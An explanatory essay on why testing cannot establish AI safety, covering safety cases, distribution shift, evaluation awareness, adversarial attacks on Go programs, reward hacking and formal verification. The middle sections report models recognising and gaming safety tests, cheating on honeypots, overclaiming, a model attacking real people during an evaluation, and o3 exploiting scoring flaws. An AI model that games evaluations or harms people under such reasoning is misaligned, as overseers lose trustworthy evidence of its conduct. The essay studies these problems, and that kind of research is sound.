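
The safety record of airliners suggests that passengers are right to board them, even though nobody has tested one for 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025) that testing alone cannot justify the confidence aviation needs, so engineers also study how the aircraft's systems work and how they were built. Engineers in many industries present the results as an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated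 use.

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For a lift, the main claim might be that it is safe for the public to use in a particular building. A smaller claim beneath it might be that the doors stay shut while the car is moving, and the evidence might include a wiring diagram, tests of the lock and maintenance records. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence supports each smaller claim, and why the smaller claims together establish the main one. Reviewers can then look for gaps, such as a power cut that nobody considered.

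For a computer system, Bloomfield and Rushby want the case to establish that the requirements deal with the hazards, the specification satisfies the requirements, the program satisfies the specification, and anything extra in the program does no harm. Engineers seem to find the requirements hardest to get right. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check the software against its safety requirements. They trace such accidents to the requirements themselves. For example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

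Studying a design also lets engineers gain more confidence from each hour of testing. Suppose they have examined a system thoroughly enough to be 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours without a failure then justify expecting about 10n more, whereas an observer with no other information could expect only n more at even odds. An airline also does not need assurance for the whole life of a fleet on the first day. If the few aircraft in service will fly for 100,000 hours in the first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough at first. Experience from that year then helps to justify flying for the next, and regulators can ground the fleet if something goes wrong. Engineers could not have built up confidence in SDI this way, because its first period of real use would have lasted less than two hours.

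An assurance case is only as reliable as the judgements behind it, and the 95 per cent in this example is one of those judgements. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that expensive analyses showing accidents to be extremely improbable are "so often wrong", and added that human wickedness was not the issue.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can reach this kind of confidence about a learned system, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough. They would rather surround it with simpler systems that check and limit what it does. Their doubt would weaken if researchers learned to explain in detail how a trained network produces its behaviour.

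Developers of the most advanced models have nevertheless adopted safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has published outlines of what they might contain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that this work has left out much of what made safety cases useful. Most of it focuses on the decision to release a finished model, so the argument tends to be that the model is safe because the developer looked for problems and found none. That argument relies mainly on successful tests, so it has the limits described above. Aircraft are safe, the paper says, because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

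One proposal is to rebuild these cases around the whole life of a system. Developers would list the hazards at the start, remove those they could, reduce the others, and record who had accepted the remaining risk. To reduce the danger that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, the developer could limit what the model learns about the subject, train it to refuse such requests, add safeguards for the requests that still get through, and monitor the model after release. This would give reviewers several kinds of evidence. It is harder to say how much confidence the evidence would add, because the proposal does not attach probabilities to these steps.

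### Has AI safety borrowed only the words?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, make a harsher criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI developers and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using the established terms of safety engineering while dropping the requirements that gave them meaning. They worry most about military uses, where an official might approve a system because its paperwork uses familiar terms.

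Khlaaf and West's main example is the safety case. Traditionally, it shows that a system, in a particular use and setting, meets a limit on risk that someone other than the engineers has already set. They complain that AI developers instead claim, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving an acceptable probability. They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming", which in computer security means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI it has come to mean trying to make a model produce harmful output, often with no particular use in mind.

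The missing limits matter more than the choice of words, because a test result cannot show that a system is safe enough until somebody has decided how safe it has to be. Khlaaf and West point to the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective equipment. At the strictest level, the equipment may fail at most 1 in 10,000 times when it has to act. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 representative tests without a failure would support that figure, and an AI company could easily run that many. But the company would first have to say what the model was protecting, where, and from what.

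Bloomfield and Rushby independently reached a similar view. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* divides the engineering of critical systems into eight steps. Even an ambitious proposal for AI with mathematical safety guarantees covered only three of them, omitting hazard analysis, requirements checking and the overall assurance case.

Defenders of the AI developers can reasonably reply that a general-purpose model has no single setting and that its developer cannot know everything customers will build with it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this makes the traditional approach hard to apply. Feakins and colleagues add that many of safety engineering's quantitative methods will probably work poorly for such complex and unpredictable systems, and that engineers in established industries also use qualitative arguments. Feakins and colleagues criticise the new safety cases but say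 the tests behind them have significant rigour.

The reply is strongest against Khlaaf and West's claim that work on alignment and dangerous capabilities is not really about safety. Engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, which includes a model that deceives its operators or helps make weapons. Feakins and colleagues put both dangers into a conventional safety case without difficulty.

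The newness of AI is a weaker defense for failing to specify acceptable failure limits and settings for use. It explains why developers have not met the old requirements, but they cannot be as confident as if they had. They can still publish their test results and say what failure rate those results cannot rule out. The company or hospital using a model for a particular purpose is better placed to specify the setting and the failures it could tolerate.

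## When test conditions differ from use

The 3/n rule holds only if a system meets the same mix of cases in use as in testing. Often it does not, because testers can try only the cases they think of and can stage. More tests of the same kind will not find failures that occur only in other cases.

### What more testing cannot fix

Suppose that a share q of the cases a system meets in use are of kinds that nobody tested. Call its failure rate on the tested kinds p and its failure rate on the untested kinds r. Its overall failure rate is then

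(1 − q)p + qr.

More tests lower the upper limit on p. They reveal nothing about r, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the system fails on every unfamiliar case, r is 1 and the overall rate is (1 − q)p + q. This is never more than

p + q.

If q is 1 per cent, the limits work out as follows.

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper limit for tested kinds of case | Upper limit for all cases |
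|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1.0003% |

The first thousand tests are well worth running, but the next 999,000 lower the limit by only 0.3 percentage points. No number of tests can bring it below 1 per cent.

The true rate may be much lower, since many systems cope well with new cases. If this system failed on one unfamiliar case in twenty, those cases would add only 0.05 percentage points to its failure rate. Engineers may have good reasons to expect a low r, such as knowing how the program handles any input outside its normal range. But they have to get those reasons from studying the system, not from counting successful tests.

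Testers cannot learn q, the share of real cases unlike anything they tested, from their own tests. They need to sample real use. If they pick 3,000 real cases at random and every one resembles something they tested, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent for q. A chatbot's developer could repeat this every week, although deciding what counts as a resemblance takes judgement.

SDI's engineers had no data from real use. They were preparing for a single war, so in their case q is best understood as the probability that the Soviet attack would differ in some important way from every attack they had simulated. To meet Parnas's illustrative standard of 1 in 1,000, the engineers would have had to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that they had simulated the right kind of attack, or have separate grounds for thinking that the software could handle a different kind. Even a million simulated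 battles would not have established what kind of attack would come or whether the software could handle one unlike those simulated.

Even realistic tests do not eliminate q. The military aircraft that Parnas described still showed bugs in combat after their flight tests, and the Patriot's timing error mattered only once its operators left the system running for days. In both cases, people survived to report the problem, and engineers could add the new situation to their tests. Use gradually reduces q in this way, provided that people can still fix the system and use it again after a failure.

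### Distribution shift

Machine learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. A spam filter trained on last year's messages faces a small shift every day as senders change their wording.

Ordinary programs also meet unexpected inputs, but learned systems have an extra difficulty, because training picks up any pattern that predicts the right answer, including accidental ones. A program that learns to recognise tractors from photographs in which nearly all the tractors stand in fields may learn to recognise fields instead. Developers commonly set aside some of their data for testing, but those photographs will also show tractors in fields, so the program will pass. It may then miss a tractor on a motorway. Testing it on ten times as many photographs from the same collection would make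 the developers more confident without revealing the problem.

The difference between test and use can be harder to see with AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, running programs and reading files. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured this difference at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied what agents do when they come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. For instance, an agent told to free up disk space might find a note asking people not to delete a certain folder. Hsu and Arnesen compared how often agents decided correctly in safety evaluations with how often they did so when facing comparable decisions in real use.

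All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, whereas people usually fear that a model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Even so, developers can't rely on the tests to err on the safe side. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing, so a developer comparing two models could prefer the worse one because it had better guessed the evaluation's purpose. An average over everyday decisions also gives little information about rare and dangerous ones, where models might do worse in real use than in tests.

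Some of this gap may be ordinary distribution shift, but Hsu and Arnesen suspect that at least part of it comes from the models guessing what the evaluation is for, which missile-defence software could not have done.

### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike SDI's computers, current language models were trained on a great deal of text about AI testing, and they can often detect when a situation looks staged. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) identifies inconsistent details as one clue and advises software builders to give their test environments realistic data and tool responses. For example, an office email account would look staged if every message had arrived on the same afternoon.

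Evaluation awareness makes q much harder to keep small. Suppose a model behaves differently when it classifies a situation as a test. If it classified every test correctly and never mistook real use for a test, all real use would be of an untested kind and q would be 100 per cent, however closely the tests otherwise copied real use.

No model is known to be that extreme, but the ability to recognize tests has spread quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The reasoning text of one of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, described a scenario as probably fictional. According to Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, OpenAI has acknowledged that the ability grows with each generation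 of its models, and that this makes it hard to measure how often they break rules outside the laboratory.

The highest figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their developers release them. On 2 December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

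Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests without a failure, and in 960 of them the model considers that it may be in a test. If the developer trusts only the other 40, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from roughly 0.3 per cent to about 7 per cent. Getting back to 0.3 per cent would take about 25,000 tests.

This calculation is too harsh in one way, because a model may consider the possibility that it is being tested, dismiss it and carry on as usual. It may also consider that possibility during real use, which would make testing and use less different than they seem. But the calculation is also too generous, because the 40 remaining runs are not a random sample. They may be the ones in which the scenario was too simple to give the model any reason to suspect a test.

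Models do not always write such suspicions down, so Anthropic also looks for them in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes how the company did this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each transcript of an automated safety audit. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked awareness of the test to a definite choice the model had made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts. The figures for three other Anthropic models were 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

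AISI's 96 per cent and Anthropic's 43 per cent do not conflict, because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. But the lower figure is in some respects more worrying. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness had changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The model might have been more careful because it thought people were watching, or less careful because it thought nothing was at stake.

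### Whether behaviour changes

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what it does. peralice (2026) tried this on Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse and is available to everyone.

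The experiment used a honeypot, a task that offers the model a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

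Other results in the same post suggest that this affects the scores developers rely on. On a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, so Fable looked more honest. But when peralice gave Fable an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, it cheated. The post's tentative conclusion was that Fable lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5, and is better mainly at avoiding traps it can recognise.

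The work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative. The warning experiment used a single honeypot, and peralice had picked the line from earlier work because it seemed the most revealing. Still, a fall from 34 to 7 per cent is large, and the small change in Fable 5.1 makes it less likely that the line affects all models the same way.

Hsu and Arnesen seem at first to have found the opposite. In their experiment, telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it the objective of the evaluation did change its score substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

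The two results may be compatible. Besides announcing a test, the line that peralice used mentioned that the test measured "agent behaviour", which reveals much of the objective. A model that expects a test of programming skill has a reason to cheat if that raises its score, while a model that expects a test of its conduct has a reason not to. Telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a test of programming speed could check this explanation. If the explanation is right, cheating should stay common or even increase.

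It would also mean that counting how often a model mentions a test is a poor measure of the problem. Two models might both suspect a test in 96 per cent of runs, but only the one that worked out what the testers wanted to see would give misleading results.

### Mistaking real use for a test

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that other people rely on) against real people unconnected to the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to find out why.

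Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently went ahead in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that the attack would harm real people, which suggests that honest mistakes don't fully explain its behavior. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

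This weakens a common excuse developers can give when a model misbehaves in a test, which is that the model knew nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that behaves recklessly whenever it thinks a situation is fake will be dangerous in any real situation it mistakes for a fake. The model's stated reasons also may not be the ones that produced its behaviour.

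When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a safe model and one only pretending to be safe would both behave well. A failure counts against the model whether or not it suspected a test, but a success is weaker evidence of safety if the model had guessed what the testers were looking for.

This difficulty has already led Anthropic and AISI to disagree about why newer models behaved better, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better scores on the same tests cannot show whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of the test. It should continue in real use if training explains it, but much of it may disappear if awareness does.

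### What the developers conclude

Anthropic's published view has become more cautious. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations seemed largely to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". According to cheema, the company also acknowledges that such awareness affects its confidence in its models' safety. So Anthropic knows how Mythos 5.2 behaved in its audits but is less sure than it would like that the model will behave the same way elsewhere.

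The *Risk Report* also distinguishes two dangers that tests are not equally likely to catch. Under pervasive misalignment, a model has harmful tendencies in nearly every situation, and ordinary testing has a good chance of exposing them unless the model hides them. Context-dependent misalignment means that the harmful tendencies appear only in certain situations. If those situations fall within the untested share q, tests will not reveal the problem even if the model is hiding nothing. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from unknown cases of context-dependent misalignment is low, but concedes that some may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

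### Tests built from real use

The most direct way to make q smaller is to build tests from records of real use. A developer takes a random sample of past conversations, removes personal information, gives the users' messages to a new model and checks what it does. If 30,000 such conversations produce no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.01 per cent on the failure rate. The developer doesn't need to add q to this limit as long as people keep using the model in the same way. The messages also contain fewer clues that they are part of a test, because users wrote them for their own purposes.

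The method works less well for agents. Once a new model does something the old one did not, such as opening a different file, the rest of the record no longer fits. Someone then has to simulate what the computer would have returned, and any inconsistency in the simulation is a new clue that the model is being tested.

Past use can also be a poor guide to future use. Customers use a more capable model for new kinds of work, and may give it access to systems they would not have trusted its predecessor with. Records of everyday use contain few emergencies, and they cannot show how a model would behave in a situation that has never arisen. For the gravest failures, a developer who relies on these records is in much the same position as SDI's engineers, who could not test their software in a real missile attack.

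Comparing a test with real use can at least show how misleading the test is. OpenAI has begun tracking the difference between evaluations and production that Hsu and Arnesen measured. If a model decides correctly in 80 per cent of test cases and 95 per cent of comparable real ones, its developer knows something is wrong with the test. Developers can make this comparison only after the model is in use, so it helps more with the next model than with the current one.

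### More realistic scenarios

Testers have to invent scenarios for situations that the records do not contain, and they can try to make these scenarios more convincing. For example, they can fill a simulated company with years of consistent correspondence and make its software return plausible error messages. This removes the most obvious signs that the scenario is a test.

It is doubtful how much making tests more realistic can help. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people, and when the situation was recreated, the model still produced reasons to think that such people were simulated. If a model can take a real situation for a simulation, a more realistic test may not convince it either. Some situations are also suspicious in themselves, such as an unguarded chance to steal a large sum of money. It looks like a trap even when the supporting documents are convincing, and making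 it less tempting changes what the test measures. Giving agents access to real systems makes tests more realistic, but those tests can do real harm.

Testers can partly avoid the problem by running the same model through the same scenario with and without a strong hint that it is a test, then comparing its failure rates. In peralice's experiment, the rates differed by 27 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and 4 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 cheated more often, but its test results were a better guide to what it would do without the hint.

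The ideal is a difference of zero, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic also asks for this in its published principles for Claude, which say it is prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". If a model were invariant, tests would be just as informative even if it recognised every one. But a small measured difference does not prove that a model is invariant, because it may have suspected a test even without the hint. In that case, both runs show only how it behaves when it suspects it is being observed.

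### Reading and altering the model's awareness

Researchers can try to get around that by working inside the model. At each step of its computation, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, h. In a common version of the method, researchers record these numbers for many test prompts and many real ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that roughly corresponds to "this is a test". The quantity h · v then measures how strongly the model represents its situation as a test. To suppress that representation, the researchers replace h with

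h − (h · v)v,

which removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose a model cheats in 5 per cent of runs normally and in 20 per cent when researchers suppress its internal representation of being tested. The lower figure probably reflects the model's awareness of the test, and the higher one may be closer to what it would do unobserved. If the rate stays at 5 per cent under suppression, developers have some reason to trust the ordinary result. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic applied this kind of experiment to Claude Mythos. Anthropic first looked for unspoken awareness in the model's internal activity, then studied whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour.

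Removing v is the only one of these remedies that directly targets the model's belief that it is being tested, but it depends on finding the right direction. Test prompts may also be tidier than real ones, more dramatic or more often about ethics, and v will pick up some of those differences. Removing it could therefore make a model behave worse by taking away part of its understanding of ethical problems, and the result would look the same as a model that had stopped pretending. Researchers can check for this by removing other directions of similar strength and seeing whether behaviour changes as much.

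If the model also represents its suspicion in some way that v does not capture, its behaviour stays the same and the developers make the opposite error of concluding that awareness made no difference. In any case, they have tested an altered model rather than the one that customers will use. Methods that estimate rare failures by changing a model's internal activity have the same weakness.

For now, the published figures for Mythos 5.2 mainly show how often its awareness of a test seems to have influenced a choice. To correct a test result, a developer would need to know how much that influence changed the failure rate. With a figure of 43 per cent, the measured failure rate could still be accurate, too low or even too high.

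Developers also watch what their models do outside formal tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour. Monitoring internal use comes closest to Parnas's third source of confidence, use and repair. Developers don't have to make the situations convincing, because they are real, but the model can do actual harm in them.

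## Adversaries, missing specifications and the limits of proof

An enemy looks for the cases that testers missed and deliberately produces them, which is why Parnas put the unknown enemy first among his six characteristics.

### A specification the enemy can make wrong

An enemy could exploit the assumptions built into fire-control software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soviet missiles burn their engines for three minutes and the programmers have the sensors check each bright spot every ten seconds, which gives about 18 observations of each missile. To ignore sunlight glinting off clouds, they add a filter that discards any spot seen fewer than six times.

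The enemy then builds an engine that burns out in 50 seconds. Each missile appears in only five observations, so the filter discards them all. The program has met its specification, so checking the code against that specification would not have revealed a fault. The programmers could lower the threshold to four, though this would cause more false alarms, but they have to choose the threshold before the war, and the enemy can then design an engine to evade it.

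Most engineers work with some uncertainty. A bridge builder does not know how hard the wind will blow next winter, but the wind does not adapt to the bridge's weaknesses as an enemy would. The overall failure rate is (1 − q)p + qr, where q is the share of cases that are of untested kinds, p is the failure rate on tested kinds, and r is the failure rate on untested kinds. In ordinary use, q may be small. But an enemy who finds an untested kind of attack that always works can use only that kind. Then q and r are both 1, and the defence fails every time, however low p is.

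The Soviet Union would have faced difficulties too. Its engineers would have had to discover or guess the filter's threshold, and redesigning a missile takes years. They could not have rehearsed against the real defence any more than the Americans could have rehearsed the attack. People who attack learned systems often have an easier task, because they can test their ideas on the system itself.

### Inputs chosen to make a system fail

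An adversarial example is an input that somebody has designed to make a learned system go wrong. The best-known ones are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice. For small changes to a photograph, a classifier's score for "school bus" behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

An attacker can change every value by a tiny amount ε, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Every change then lowers the score, by a total of

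ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score falls by about 6, which can easily turn a confident answer into a wrong one. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.015, so a tester could add random noise to a million photographs and miss the failure that this calculation reveals at once.

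The board game Go is a good test of whether more capable systems also have such weaknesses, because the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches possible continuations before it moves. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to play against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. The adversary could look up how KataGo's network would respond in any position, but could not see the network's numerical weights.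 It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary exploited the rules for ending a game. It led KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took about 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

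When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got an adversary with a completely different strategy. It builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. This "cyclic attack" won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo playing well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often corrected this only one move before it lost the ring. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, its estimate could stay high for many moves after its position had become hopeless.

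The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, but people can learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

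An ordinary match in July 2026 shows how strange that is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, 凤凰网 reported, but he received two extra stones in each game. Most people in the Go world had expected KataGo to win despite the handicap.

### Attempts to defend the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate fell to almost zero. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47 per cent of games with a slightly different ring of stones.

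Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own method, with much more training. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, so that the program learned to resist each new adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly instead of building up from small local patterns. KataGo's developer had suggested that relying on local patterns might explain why the program misjudged large rings.

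| Defence | Games won by the original adversary | Games won by an adversary trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% |

In the last column, the defended programs examined about 65,000 positions before each move, so their losses were not due to too little search. Most of the new adversaries still used rings, with differences that human players found subtle and no harder to handle. One adversary instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that used less search.

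The defences did make attacks harder. A separate adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Finding new attacks over the nine rounds also took about 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Since any fixed attack is easy to defend against, Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a secure Go program. But rings come in a huge number of variations, and little drives an adversary to find a second one once the first one works.

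In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues got a better result by alternating convolutional and transformer layers (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). On 24 games from the original attack, the estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70 to 24 per cent. However, those games came from an adversary trained against KataGo, and the researchers did not report training a new one against their own network. The table shows how much difference a new adversary can make.

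The KataGo project switched its self-play training to transformer networks in August 2026. In its announcements, the project describes these networks as stronger and more efficient but reports no tests against cyclic attacks. Better ordinary play did not protect earlier versions from these attacks.

Tseng and colleagues also suggested training programs against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this approach in the fighting game Street Fighter. Programs trained in two-player competition were generally harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but a new opponent trained to exploit them learned to beat every one of them more than half the time. Language-model safeguards seem to follow a similar pattern, since the attacking model in *GPT-Red* (2026) switched to new strategies whenever the defending models learned to resist its old ones.

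The Go results go further than Parnas's argument in one respect. The rules of Go fit on a page and always determine who has won, so KataGo's developers had a complete specification of the goal. The program still failed in situations that an opponent could bring about. A good specification is therefore not enough for a learned system, because training may not make the system meet it in every situation.

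But Go also gives attackers an unusual advantage. Wang and colleagues could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of KataGo, and losing had no consequences. Soviet planners would have had no copy of the American software. An AI company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for suspicious behaviour, block users and change the model. Secrecy gives only partial protection, though. Without further training, the adversary trained against KataGo also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs.

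### When training finds the loophole

A missing specification can cause trouble even without an outside enemy. In specification gaming, a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they meant. If a cleaning robot's score depends on how little dirt its camera sees, the robot can raise its score by pushing the dirt under a rug.

Training encourages this because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Write the score as

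S = V + E,

where V is the real value of the behaviour to the designers and E is the error in their scoring. Honest cleaning might have V = 70 and E = 0. Hiding the dirt might have V = 10 and E = 90, for a score of 100. Training on S alone will favour hiding the dirt once the robot has tried it. The designers' mistake may be one that no customer would ever have run into by chance, but training tries so many behaviours that it may well find it.

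In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model exploited flaws in the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30 per cent. One task called for a faster program, but o3 instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that. On another, larger set of tasks the rate was below 1 per cent. METR thought the difference was partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the first set. A model that can see how it is scored poses a danger similar to that of an enemy who learns the threshold in a noise filter.

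Developers can correct a flawed scoring rule, but only if they notice the flaw. SDI's programmers could not have made such a correction during a war. The problem did not end with o3, since peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable scoring.

### Proofs about larger programs

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, seems to avoid both problems. Unlike a test, which covers one input at a time, a proof can cover every possible input, including those an enemy has not thought of yet.

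Parnas raised two objections to relying on proofs of program correctness for SDI. At the time, researchers could verify only programs of up to about 500 lines, and SDI would need millions of lines. He also argued that a proof means little without a specification that people can trust.

Later work has made the first objection outdated. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues described a proof covering about 8,700 lines of C code in the core of an operating system, the part that controls the computer's memory and keeps programs apart. CompCert, a compiler that translates C into instructions a processor can run, also has a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues tested it alongside other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) and found hundreds of errors in the others. Every other compiler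 had errors of one kind, but the researchers found none of that kind in the verified part of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

These proofs required a lot of work. The seL4 proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code, and took roughly 20 person-years. At the same rate, 10 million lines of SDI software would have needed 230 million lines of proof and 23,000 person-years. These estimates are probably too low, because larger programs have more interactions between their parts.

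AI could greatly reduce this cost. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested language models on thousands of formal specifications, asking for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but on only 27 per cent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. In 2026, AI systems produced large machine-checked proofs in mathematics. People don't need to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a much simpler program checks every step.

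The theory of computation does not rule out verifying large programs either, although the "halting problem" is sometimes taken to mean that it does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers only need a proof for the program they plan to use. A checker can return "correct", "incorrect" or "don't know", and programmers can rewrite the program until the checker can confirm that it is correct.

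### A proof needs the right specification

The second objection has held up better. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. An AI system rewarded for producing verified programs might well find the empty-list program before one that actually sorts, so getting specifications right matters more when proofs are easy to produce.

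Checking that a formal statement matches what was intended is easier in mathematics than in software. The statement of a famous problem is usually short, and mathematicians may have studied it for decades before anyone proves it, whereas the specification of a large program can be long and new, and few people may have read it closely.

Verified programs have failed for this kind of reason. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that ran across several computers and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about the surrounding software, mistakes in the specifications and faults in the verification tools, and none was in the verified protocols. Proofs also rely on assumptions about hardware, and a proof that ignores timing cannot rule out leaks that depend on it. In 2018, researchers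 disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that let attackers extract secrets from ordinary processors, partly by timing their operations.

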